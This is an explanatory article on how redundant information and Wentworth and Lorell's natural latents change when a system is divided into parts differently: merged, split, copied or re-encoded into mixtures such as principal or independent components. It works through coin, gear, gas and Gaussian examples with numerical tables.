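# How redundant information depends on the way a system is divided into parts

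## What does it mean for information to be redundant across the parts of a system?

Information is redundant across the parts of a system when several parts each carry it, so that one could recover it from any one of them alone. Engineers build redundancy into backups and error-correcting codes to guard against loss. The researcher John Wentworth, later with David Lorell, has used the idea in a theory of concepts, in which a good concept is a summary of a system that one can recover from many of its parts. What counts as redundant may therefore change depending on whether one divides the same system into atoms, regions of space, moments in time or repeated observations.

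Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a gear spinning in a gearbox. Anyone who measures the atoms in one small patch of the metal and averages their velocities around the gear's centre can estimate how fast the whole gear turns. Any other patch would give nearly the same estimate. The gear's speed also predicts the average motion of patches that nobody has measured. The rattling of a particular atom shows up in that atom and faintly in its neighbours, but a patch on the far side of the gear carries no usable trace of it, so measuring one doesn't help predict the other.

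Part of the appeal of this test is that it doesn't depend on what anybody wants. People usually judge a summary by its use. A mechanic wants the gear's speed, while someone looking for the origin of a crack wants the state of one particular tooth, and each can ignore what the other needs. Redundancy depends instead on probabilities, specifically on what one patch reveals about the others. Two observers with different aims can inspect different patches and both learn the rotation speed. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical introduction to the theory, compares the choice of concepts to taking books off a shelf, "where the environment (not the agent) is the librarian".

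### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

To state the idea exactly one needs a few standard quantities. A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability, such as the outcome of a coin flip. Its entropy, H(X), measures how uncertain one is about X before looking:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

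Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and writes down the outcome, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Someone who reads the record still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin. If the record were always correct, the conditional entropy would be 0, which means that X determines Y.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). For the coin and its faulty record, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

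Total correlation extends the same idea to any number of variables. One adds up their separate entropies and subtracts the entropy of all of them taken together:

H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X1, ..., Xn)

Three perfect records of one fair coin flip have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. For two variables, total correlation equals mutual information.

Total correlation measures every kind of dependence, including kinds that one would not naturally call redundancy. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and a third variable records whether they match, the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Yet any two of these variables are independent, and the dependence appears only when all three are considered together.

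### What survives resampling

Wentworth's first formal definition of redundant information is based on a repeated random procedure. The procedure starts with a value for every part. It picks a part at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from that part's distribution given the current values of all the other parts. It repeats this for a very long time. A detail that only one part carries is lost the first time that part is picked, but a detail that the other parts also carry returns with the new value, because the draw depends on their values.

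Let X0 be the initial values of all the parts together, and X∞ their final values. The redundant information is I(X0; X∞), the number of bits about the initial state that can still be recovered from the final state. Statisticians use essentially the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions, but they consider lasting dependence on the initial state a defect.

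Suppose the two parts are the coin and its written record. If the record is always correct, either part can be discarded and redrawn from the other without loss. If the paper reads H, for example, the coin's new value is heads again. This can be repeated forever, so I(X0; X∞) is 1 bit. If the record is instead wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a one-in-ten chance of introducing an error, and nothing later corrects it. After ten alternating redraws, the newest value matches the original record only about 55% of the time, so the two share less than a hundredth of a bit. In the limit I(X0; X∞) is 0, even though the mutual information between coin and record is 0.531 bits.

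When a system has two parts, the redundant information is whatever one can compute with certainty from either part alone. Information theorists have studied this quantity since 1973 under the name Gács–Körner common information, and a little noise can eliminate it. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of a bit that copies another fair bit, except that one time in a hundred an independent fair coin flip replaces the copy. This reduces the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.955, but it reduces the Gács–Körner common information from 1 bit to 0.

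Real gears are noisy, so if the resampling ran forever, a finite gear might have no redundant information. Wentworth addresses this by considering very large systems. Suppose we take n independent measurements of a stick's length, each with a typical error of σ, then alternately redraw the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. The average of the measurements shifts by about σ/√n in each round, so after T rounds it has drifted by about σ√(T/n). This drift is small if n is much larger than T, but it erases the original length if T is much larger than n. The result therefore depends on whether n or T goes to infinity first, a problem Wentworth left for a mathematician to resolve.

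### Natural latents

The later definition describes the redundant information directly, as a variable, instead of using the endless procedure. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a latent, written Λ, which is a variable added to a model to summarise or explain the parts. They place two conditions on it.

Mediation requires the parts to be independent of one another given Λ:

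P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ)

The parts share information only through Λ. If the equation holds only approximately, the mediation error is the total correlation that remains among the parts given Λ. If Λ is a constant, conditioning on it removes no correlation, so the error is the entire total correlation of the parts.

Strong redundancy requires each part alone to determine Λ. Formally, H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every i, where ε is a small tolerance that equals zero in the exact case.

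Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. A constant is perfectly redundant because there is nothing to find out about it, and the complete state of the system is a perfect mediator. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, and in that sense it captures all the information that the parts share and nothing else. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent over well-separated regions. One can estimate it precisely from any region, and given the temperature, the detailed molecular motions in one region reveal practically nothing about those in another.

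A more lenient condition, weak redundancy, requires only that Λ can still be worked out when any one part is missing, or H(Λ | all parts except Xi) ≤ ε for every i. For example, if a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times, any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as the full set, while a single roll gives hardly any estimate. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) gives figures for a similar case, in which 24 instruments measure one normally distributed quantity, each with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. Leaving out one instrument loses 0.03 bits of information about the quantity, while relying on one instrument alone loses 2.14 bits.

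The resampling procedure detects weak redundancy, because a quantity Λ keeps its value at every step if and only if the remaining parts always determine it. So in a system with finitely many possible states, I(X0; X∞) is the entropy of the largest latent that is weakly redundant without error. With two parts, weak and strong redundancy are the same, because leaving one part out leaves a single part. With three or more, information can be weakly redundant even when none is strongly redundant, as the last row shows (all figures in bits).

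| Parts | Total correlation | Survives endless resampling | Readable from every single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and flawless record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin and record with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Three flawless records of one flip | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two flips and a note of whether they match | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, any two variables determine the third, so resampling leaves the whole state unchanged. Recovering that state takes two variables, whereas one patch is enough in the gear example. Wentworth and Lorell now prefer strong redundancy for a more practical reason: it yields much tighter error bounds.

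A system need not have a natural latent. For example, three flips of a coin of unknown bias have none in the strong sense. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is not enough to determine it. A single flip determines at most its own outcome, which the other two flips do not determine.

Even where the parts plainly share something, noise forces a compromise. For the coin with the faulty record, one might take Λ to be the coin itself. It mediates exactly, but a reader of the record falls 0.469 bits short of knowing it. A constant is perfectly redundant and leaves all 0.531 bits of dependence unexplained. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an accounting rule that covers every choice in between. For each of two parts, take the information about Λ that this part lacks and the other would supply. The two amounts add up to

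I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + the mediation error

The simplest exact mediator for the faulty record carries 0.873 bits, so the two shortfalls add up to at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. No latent over these two parts makes every error zero, so the theory has to use approximations almost everywhere.

### Why two natural latents over the same parts agree

The central theorem of the 2025 paper is that if Λ mediates between the parts, and another latent Λ′ is strongly redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

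The proof is short when there are two parts and no errors. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent once we fix a value of Λ. By redundancy, Λ′ is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. If Λ′ could still vary with Λ fixed, X1 and X2 would be dependent, because each determines Λ′. So Λ′ has only one value for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

The result degrades gently when the conditions hold only approximately. If the mediation error is ε_med and the redundancy error is ε_red, then

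H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reaches the same conclusion using ordinary entropy inequalities. The argument works with any two non-overlapping groups of parts, as long as Λ′ can be read from each.

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The majority side is nearly redundant across the batches. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the majority side in the first averages 0.058 bits, most of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

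A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other one. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. They carry the same information even if they look different, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. When the conditions hold approximately, each latent leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

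Wentworth and Lorell use this result to determine when two agents, Alice and Bob, can translate each other's concepts. The agents might be two people, a person and an AI system, or scientists on either side of a change of theory. They make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with entirely different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Because Bob could use X1 or X2 itself as his mediator, a latent with this guarantee must be readable from X1 alone and from X2 alone.

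The guarantee depends on the agents' predictions matching. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* gives a counterexample in which the predictions are nearly equal but the latents are not nearly equivalent.

Whether information is redundant also depends on how the system is divided into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob "can agree (or converge) on some way to break up X", where X is everything that both of them predict. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the resulting observables as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this. If Alice and Bob divided X differently from each other, the theorem would give no reason to expect their latents to match.

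### Where the parts enter

The entropy of the whole state, H(X1, ..., Xn), stays the same however the variables are grouped, but the other quantities depend on the individual parts. Total correlation adds up the entropy of each part. Resampling discards one part at a time, so the division into parts determines how much is lost in each step and how much remains to restore it. Mediation requires the parts to become independent, and strong redundancy requires each part to suffice alone.

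Whether a gear's speed is redundant across its parts depends on how large the parts are. Wentworth's example uses patches of about a hundred atoms, which are too small for many gears. At room temperature, the thermal velocity of an iron atom in any given direction is typically around 200 metres per second, so the average over a hundred atoms still fluctuates by about 20 metres per second, faster than the rims of many gears move. Over several million atoms, which fill a cube about 40 nanometres across and still far too small to see, the fluctuation falls to about a tenth of a metre per second. The speed of an ordinary gear is therefore redundant across patches of that size, but not strongly redundant across individual atoms.

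There are two ways to choose the parts of a system. One is to regroup the variables already given. A thousand die rolls can be treated as a thousand parts or as two parts of 500, and the gear's atoms can be grouped into many small patches or a few large ones. Each grouping keeps every variable whole and puts it in exactly one part, but the choice of grouping can determine whether a natural latent exists.

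The other way to divide a system differently is to change variables, replacing the original ones with mixtures of them. For example, one can describe two particles by their midpoint and the distance from one to the other, instead of by their positions. Regrouping the positions could not produce these new variables, because each one depends on both particles. No information is lost, since the two positions can be computed from the new variables. Two people who use the different descriptions will agree on every prediction about the particles, but may still disagree about what is redundant.

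## What changes when parts are merged, split or copied?

Regrouping a system's variables can reduce its redundant information from two bits to zero without splitting any variable. Suppose two people watch the same two fair coin flips, a and b, and each writes the results on two slips of paper, one per flip. The first person's slips are X1 = a and X2 = b, and the second person's are X3 = a and X4 = b. We can treat the slips as four separate parts (1|2|3|4), group them by person (12|34) or group them by flip (13|24).

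*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) formally defines merging as a map that assigns each original variable to one of a smaller number of "super variables". Each super variable is the list of all the variables assigned to it, so merging involves no averaging and loses no detail. The four slips together have an entropy of 2 bits under all three partitions, but the measures of redundancy differ (all figures in bits).

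| Partition | Readable from every single part | Survives endless resampling | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate slips | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grouped by person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grouped by coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four separate slips, a strongly redundant latent must be readable from both X1, which shows only a, and X2, which shows only b. The flips are independent, so the latent must be a constant. Resampling discards one slip at a time, and the other person's slip for the same coin restores its value, so both bits survive. The slips have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits jointly, so the total correlation is 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

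When the slips are grouped by person, each part records both flips. Either part is enough to recover the whole state, so when resampling discards one person's slips, the other person's slips can be used to restore them. The total correlation is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits.

When the slips are grouped by coin, one part holds both records of a and the other holds both records of b. Resampling the first part now discards both records of a at once. The records of b contain no information about a, so the new value is a fresh coin flip, written twice. The two slips in each part always match, so each part has an entropy of only 1 bit, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

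The natural latents also depend on the division. When the parts are the two people's records, the pair (a, b) is an exact natural latent. When the parts are the two coins, a constant is a natural latent because the coins are independent. When the parts are the four separate slips, there is no exact natural latent, because only constants are redundant across the slips and a constant leaves 2 bits of dependence unexplained.

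Four slips can be divided into two parts in seven ways, each with an exact natural latent. In two of these divisions, both parts include records of both flips, so the latent is (a, b). In four, one part is a single slip, and the latent is the flip recorded on it. The remaining division groups the slips by coin, and its latent is a constant. The latent therefore contains 2 bits, 1 bit or 0 bits depending on the division, and when it contains 1 bit, that bit can be either a or b.

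### What merging does to a given latent

Some changes are predictable. Take any latent Λ and merge two parts, XA and XB, leaving the rest alone. A larger part can't reveal less about Λ than either of its pieces did:

H(Λ | XA, XB) ≤ H(Λ | XA), and likewise for XB

The strong redundancy error is the largest value of H(Λ|Xi) over all the parts, so merging either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

The mediation error is the total correlation that remains given Λ:

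H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn|Λ)

Merging XA and XB into one part replaces H(XA|Λ) + H(XB|Λ) with H(XA, XB|Λ), which lowers the error by I(XA; XB|Λ). This quantity is never negative. Any dependence between XA and XB that remains given Λ is now within a single part, and mediation doesn't restrict dependence within a part.

An exact natural latent therefore remains a natural latent when parts are merged, as long as at least two parts are left. If the latent is only approximate, merging does not increase its errors. For example, if temperature is a natural latent over a hundred well-separated regions of a gas, it is also a natural latent over two groups of fifty. By the uniqueness theorem, any other natural latent over those two groups carries the same information.

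It follows that if two partitions have different natural latents, no partition finer than both can have one. If it did, its latent would still be a natural latent after merging parts to form either partition, so it would have to match both of their latents. In the slips example, grouping by person gives (a, b) and grouping by coin gives a constant, so the four separate slips can't have an exact natural latent. These rules don't relate the two groupings to each other, since neither is coarser than the other.

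Splitting a part can break either mediation or redundancy. If each person's slips are treated as separate parts, (a, b) still mediates perfectly, but each slip shows only one of the two flips, so the redundancy error rises from 0 to 1 bit. In a gear, mediation can fail instead. Two distant patches may share nothing except the speed of rotation, but if one patch is split in half, the atoms on either side of the split push on each other, so the halves share vibrations that the speed doesn't explain.

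Merging can also create a natural latent where there was none. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint, meaning a quantity that one can compute from any single part and that has the same value whichever part is used. The separate slips satisfy two constraints, X1 = X3 and X2 = X4, but neither involves all four slips. Grouping the slips by person combines the two into one constraint that both parts share.

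The natural latent depends on which parts are merged. *Quantifying Synergistic Information* (Griffith, 2014) uses two independent coin flips and a note of whether they match as the standard example of synergy, which is information that variables carry together but not separately. If the second flip is merged with the note, the pair determines the first flip, which becomes a natural latent of 1 bit. Merging the first flip with the note makes the second flip the natural latent, and merging the two flips makes the note the natural latent. The natural latents under any two of these groupings are independent of each other.

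### Weak redundancy changes in the opposite direction

Merging parts can raise a given latent's weak redundancy error but never lower it, because leaving out a merged part removes more of the system. For example, the pair (a, b) has a weak redundancy error of 0 when the four slips are separate parts. When the slips are grouped by coin, the error is 1 bit, because leaving out one part removes every record of one flip.

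As parts merge, the strong error never rises and the weak error never falls, and the two are equal when only two parts are left. The error for any two-part grouping therefore lies between the weak and strong errors of the original partition. For the pair (a, b) over four separate slips, those limits are 0 and 1 bit. Grouping the slips by person gives an error of 0 bits, and grouping them by coin gives 1 bit.

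The 24 noisy instruments in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* show how wide the gap can be. Someone who keeps only m of the 24 readings loses this many bits of information about the measured quantity:

½ log2(97 / (1 + 4m))

Here 97 is 1 + 4 × 24, where 4 is the ratio of the quantity's variance to the noise variance. The formula reproduces the published errors for single instruments (first row below) and also gives the errors after merging. All figures are in bits.

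| Grouping of the 24 instruments | Lost by keeping only one group | Lost by leaving one group out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 single instruments | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| 12 pairs | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| 6 groups of 4 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| 3 groups of 8 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 2 groups of 12 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The 2.14 bits might reflect a poor choice of latent, and something other than the measured quantity might be more redundant. The test checks this by constructing a second latent, X′, from the readings. It replaces every reading simultaneously with a fresh draw from that reading's distribution given the other 23, and X′ is the full set of new values. This step mostly preserves what the readings share and removes the noise particular to each instrument.

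X′ has a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, against 2.139 for the true quantity, and a mediation error of about 0.001 bits. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proves that if any good natural latent exists, X′ can't be much worse. The bound is nine times one of the good latent's errors plus seven times the other, so no latent over the 24 separate instruments can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. The large error therefore comes mainly from treating each instrument as a part.

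If the system has only one part, the mediation condition for a natural latent holds trivially because there is no second part, and strong redundancy requires only that the latent can be read from the whole state. For the slips, a alone, b alone, the pair (a, b) and a constant would all be natural latents, although they carry different information, so the uniqueness theorem needs at least two parts.

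### How block size affects what coin flips share

Coin flips show how the size of the parts affects redundancy in a system whose parts are all alike. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two flips match with probability 2/3, so seeing one reduces the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, which means they share about 0.08 bits.

Larger blocks of flips share much more information. The order of heads and tails within a block gives no information about the other block, so one can calculate the shared information exactly, in bits, by considering only the number of heads in each block.

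| Flips in each block | Shared by two blocks | What the second block adds about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 |

Once the blocks are large, the shared information grows by about 1.7 bits for every tenfold increase in their size, while the last column levels off at half a bit. Doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information however many flips one already has. Someone who wants to know the bias as precisely as the data allow therefore always needs both blocks.

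Merging flips into blocks also doesn't make any information exactly redundant. Any sequence of flips in one block can occur with any sequence in the other, so only a constant can be computed with certainty both from the first block alone and from the second alone. Larger blocks help only with approximate redundancy, and only for a latent that ignores the finest detail of the bias.

The majority side is a latent of this kind. With one flip per block, the majority side is the outcome, and the other flip leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about it. With 1,000 flips per block, the uncertainty falls to 0.058 bits, which Wentworth and Lorell calculated by summing over all 1001 × 1001 combinations of head counts. Larger blocks reduce it further, because fewer coins are close enough to fair for the two blocks' majorities to differ. With 100,000 flips per block, the uncertainty would be about 0.006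 bits.

But the majority side accounts for only about 0.94 of the 3.88 bits that two blocks of 1,000 share, so its mediation error is 2.94 bits. Rounding the bias more finely, for example to the nearest tenth, could explain more of what the blocks share, but it also creates more boundaries near which the two blocks may round to different values.

### Grouping many parts into two or three

Wentworth and Lorell use merging to turn weak redundancy into strong redundancy. For example, they treat 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias as two parts of 500 rolls instead of 1,000 single-roll parts. Each half then gives a reasonable estimate of the bias, and the halves are independent given the bias.

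Merging the 1,000 separate rolls into two halves gives a tighter guarantee, because the error bound in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem grows with the number of parts. Two halves are still enough for translation between two agents, since the proof that their latents match needs only two parts that each suffice. The X′ construction needs three, because its proof doesn't cover the two-part case.

The grouping works only if each block is large enough to determine the latent to the precision needed. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses two batches of 1,000 rolls and says that either batch gives the bias "to reasonable precision". This qualification matters because the second block always adds half a bit. Grouping the 24 instruments into two sets of 12 reduces the strong error from 2.14 to 0.49 bits, but even thousands of instruments would bring it no lower than about half a bit.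 Reducing the error further requires rounding the latent, which can increase the mediation error, as the coin example shows.

The grouping also relies on every block containing the same information. Rolls of a single die are interchangeable, so any 500 are as good as any other 500. But suppose a player swaps the die halfway through, and the two dice have unrelated biases. The first 500 rolls then share nothing with the last 500. If the odd-numbered rolls form one part and the even-numbered rolls the other, each part contains 250 rolls of each die, and both biases are approximately redundant. Leaving out any one roll would barely affect either estimate, so one cannot tell from weak redundancy over the separate rolls that the first grouping will fail.

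In some systems, no grouping makes all the weakly redundant information strongly redundant. For example, the two flips and the note of whether they match carry 2 bits of information, all of it weakly redundant, but every way of grouping them into two parts makes only 1 bit strongly redundant.

### Adding copies

Copying can also add parts without adding information to the system. Suppose there is at first one slip for each coin, so the parts are a and b. They are independent, and every measure of redundancy is 0. A second slip for a raises the total correlation to 1 bit, because the sum of the separate entropies grows by 1 bit while the entropy of the whole stays at 2 bits. Resampling now preserves a, since each of its slips can be restored from the other. A second slip for b raises both the total correlation and the information preserved by resampling to 2 bits.

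Each extra copy of a part raises the total correlation by that part's full entropy, so enough copies can make the total correlation arbitrarily large. Resampling preserves all the information in any part that has a copy elsewhere, including details found only in that part and its copies. If every variable of a noisy system is listed twice and each entry is treated as a separate part, all of the noise counts as redundant.

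Strong redundancy is harder to increase by adding parts, because a latent must be readable from every part. A new part can only add a requirement, and a copy of an existing part adds none. Griffith includes this among the properties that a measure of redundant information about a target should have: adding a variable never raises it, and adding a copy of an existing variable leaves it unchanged. Griffith argues that copying shouldn't change synergy either, because a copy adds nothing to what the parts provide separately.

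Copying and then merging removes this protection. Two independent flips share no information, but after both are copied, each of two parts can hold one record of each flip. This is the grouping by person, which has 2 bits of strong redundancy and an exact natural latent. The same steps would make the complete state of any system redundant. Overlapping parts have a similar effect, because any variable in the overlap counts once in each part.

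Copying a part can also destroy a natural latent. For a part and its copy to be independent given Λ, Λ must determine the part completely, because a variable is independent of its own copy only when it has no uncertainty left. Suppose the description of a gas lists one region's detailed molecular state twice, as two separate parts. Any exact mediator must then include the position and velocity of every molecule in that region, which can't be determined from the other regions. Temperature is therefore no longer a natural latent, although the gas hasn't changed.

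Putting each copy in the same part as its original, as the grouping by coin does, removes the problem because the merged part has the same entropy as the original alone. Grouping by coin makes sense if the second slip is only a duplicate, like a spreadsheet column that refers to another column. If two people made separate records, grouping by person reflects the fact that one set could burn while the other survives. The probabilities of X1, X2, X3 and X4 are identical in both situations, so they can't be used to decide which grouping is appropriate.

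## What changes when the parts are replaced by mixtures of the old variables?

A change of variables can remove the redundant information from a system while preserving every detail of its state. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this as an objection to Wentworth's theory. They imagined two particles on a line, both to the left of a mark or both to the right. You can tell the side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. They argued that nothing is redundant if the particles are described by their centre of mass and separation instead.

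Physicists use both descriptions. The second is often easier for a planet and its moon, because their centre of mass moves in a straight line if nothing else pulls on them, however strongly they pull on each other.

To quantify the objection, suppose the two sides are equally likely, each particle lies within a centimetre of the mark, and all pairs of positions on the same side are equally likely. The particles have equal mass, so their centre of mass is the midpoint between them. All figures are in bits.

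| Description | Total correlation | Survives endless resampling | Readable from either part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint and separation | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

When the parts are the two positions, the side is an exact natural latent, because either position reveals it and the positions are independent once it is known. If the parts are instead the midpoint and the separation, only the midpoint reveals the side. Redrawing the midpoint from the separation makes it equally likely to fall on either side of the mark, so a single step erases the information about the side. The midpoint and separation are still dependent, because a separation of nearly a centimetre forces the midpoint to be about half a centimetre from the mark. No latent over these two parts explains that dependence and can also be read from both.

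### Two correlated Gaussian variables

With Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve, the dependence can disappear completely. Suppose X1 and X2 are jointly Gaussian, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation r is 0.9. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, give the formula for what such a pair shares, which in bits is

I(X1;X2) = −½ log2(1 − r²)

For r = 0.9 this is 1.20 bits. If we replace the two variables with their sum and difference, the covariance of the new variables is Var(X1) − Var(X2), which is 0 because the variances are equal. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new variables share no information, and a constant is an exact natural latent over them.

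None of the original 1.20 bits was exactly redundant, as with the coin and its faulty record. After 20 alternating redraws, only about a hundredth of a bit is left. The change of variables here removes the dependence that an approximate natural latent would have to explain.

The example also works in reverse. Start with two independent Gaussian variables, U with variance 1.9 and V with variance 0.1, and rotate the axes by an angle θ. The new variables are

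U cos θ + V sin θ and −U sin θ + V cos θ

Rotating U and V by an angle θ gives two variables with covariance (Var(V) − Var(U)) sin θ cos θ. A rotation of 10 degrees creates 0.29 bits of shared information. A rotation of 45 degrees creates the full 1.20 bits and restores a pair with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9, depending on the direction of rotation.

If U and V have equal variances, the covariance is 0 at every angle and no rotation makes the variables dependent. Forré (2026) states more generally, in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, that rotating any number of independent Gaussian variables of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For two variables, the graph of the distribution is a round hill that looks the same from every direction.

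This protection covers only rotations. If U and V are independent with unit variance, keeping U and replacing V with U + V loses no information, because subtracting U recovers V, but the new pair shares exactly half a bit. Replacing V with U + V/10 instead gives 3.33 bits, and the shared information grows without limit as the fraction of V shrinks toward zero. Whether the variances are equal can also depend on the units. If U is a length and V a temperature, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the variance of U by 10,000, after which a rotation does create redundancy.

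### Re-encoding one part and mixing two

Re-encoding a single part invertibly doesn't change what is redundant, whether that means switching from metres to centimetres or replacing a positive number with its logarithm. Anyone who knows the logarithm knows the number, so each part determines the same latents as before, and the parts are independent given a latent in exactly the same cases. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves that re-encoding each variable separately with a continuous one-to-one map leaves mutual information unchanged.

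An invertible map that acts on each part separately can change the entropies of continuous variables, but the changes cancel in the total correlation. For example, doubling a variable adds 1 bit to both its own entropy and the joint entropy. *Independent vector analysis*, a 2025 introduction for statisticians, gives the general rule that an invertible map changes the joint entropy by the average logarithm of the factor by which it stretches volume. When the map acts on each part separately, that logarithm is a sum with one term per part, and the average of each term is the change in that part's own entropy.

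A map that mixes parts has no such matching terms. The 45-degree rotation doesn't change the joint entropy of the Gaussian pair, because it doesn't stretch anything, but the separate entropies go from 2.05 bits each to 2.51 and 0.39 bits. Their sum falls by 1.20 bits, which is all the information the two variables shared.

In a larger system, mixing two variables has a limited effect. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, show that if one replaces X and Y with X′ and Y′, the total correlation of the whole system changes by

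I(X′;Y′) − I(X;Y)

If both particles belong to the same part, replacing their positions with their midpoint and separation only re-encodes that part, so it can't change the information that part shares with the others. With larger parts, more changes of variables therefore leave the shared information unchanged.

But a series of small mixtures can end up mixing every variable with every other, because any rotation of many variables can be built from rotations of two at a time, a fact that Stögbauer and colleagues use. Wentworth answers the objection by arguing that the locality of physics rules out such wholesale mixtures, while Jenner doubts that it rules out every reasonable mixture.

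### Procedures that look for variables with little redundancy

When variables are redundant, statisticians often replace them. The oldest standard method is principal component analysis. Pajunen and Karhunen, in *Self-Organizing Maps for Independent Component Analysis*, describe it as finding the linear mixture with the greatest variance, then the one with the next greatest, and so on, while keeping all the mixtures uncorrelated. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated mixtures are also independent.

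The readings of the 24 noisy instruments from the previous section are redundant, with a total correlation of 24.6 bits. This method replaces them with 24 principal components, which have a total correlation of 0. The first component is the average reading, up to a change of scale, and the other 23 are contrasts between instruments.

The readings still carry 3.30 bits about the measured quantity, but all of that information is now in the average and none is in the contrasts. Leaving out the average loses all 3.30 bits, whereas leaving out one original instrument lost 0.03, so the quantity is no longer even weakly redundant. Someone given only the new variables would find one that is informative and 23 that contain only noise, with no sign that the quantity could once be read from each of the 24 original instruments.

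Variables that aren't Gaussian can be uncorrelated and still dependent. For example, suppose two independent variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The new variables have zero correlation but share 0.44 bits of information, because a large value of one forces the other to be near 0. Principal component analysis can't undo this rotation, since the variances are equal and the covariance is zero at every angle.

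Independent component analysis looks for mixtures of the old variables that are as independent as possible. Stögbauer and colleagues do this by minimising total correlation, which they note researchers often call "redundancy". They first apply principal component analysis, rescale every component to unit variance, and then rotate the components until the total correlation is as low as they can get it. Among other data, they apply the method to electrical recordings from a pregnant woman. An electrode on her skin can pick up both her heartbeat and the fetus's, so both heartbeats may be redundant across electrodes. A perfect separation would put each heartbeat into its own variables.

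Forré proves that if the observed variables are invertible linear mixtures of independent sources, and at most one source is Gaussian, then their joint distribution determines the sources up to order, scale, sign and an added constant. Changing any of these leaves redundancy the same. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain informally in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that adding independent variables tends to make the result more Gaussian, so one can recognise the original sources as the least Gaussian mixtures.

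This partly answers the objection, because here the probabilities do single out one set of variables, but that set has no redundancy. If a theory of concepts took its parts from independent component analysis, a natural latent would have nothing to summarise whenever the method succeeded. On real data the method usually fails and leaves some dependence between the parts, but they would still have been chosen to make that dependence as small as possible.

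### When the mixtures can be curved

If one allows nonlinear changes of variables, independence is nearly always available. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Keep the first variable, X1. Replace the second with its percentile among the values that X2 could take given X1:

Z = P(X2 < x2 | X1 = x1)

Here x1 and x2 are the observed values of X1 and X2. In the Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9, suppose X1 = 1 and X2 = 1.2. Given X1 = 1, X2 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so 1.2 is at about the 75th percentile and Z is about 0.75. Whatever the value of X1, Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of X1. Replacing X2 with Z loses no information, because X2 can be calculated from X1 and Z.

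The same step works for any number of variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes a recursion that replaces each variable in turn with its percentile given all the earlier ones. The resulting variables are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the state of the system is a random point in a cube.

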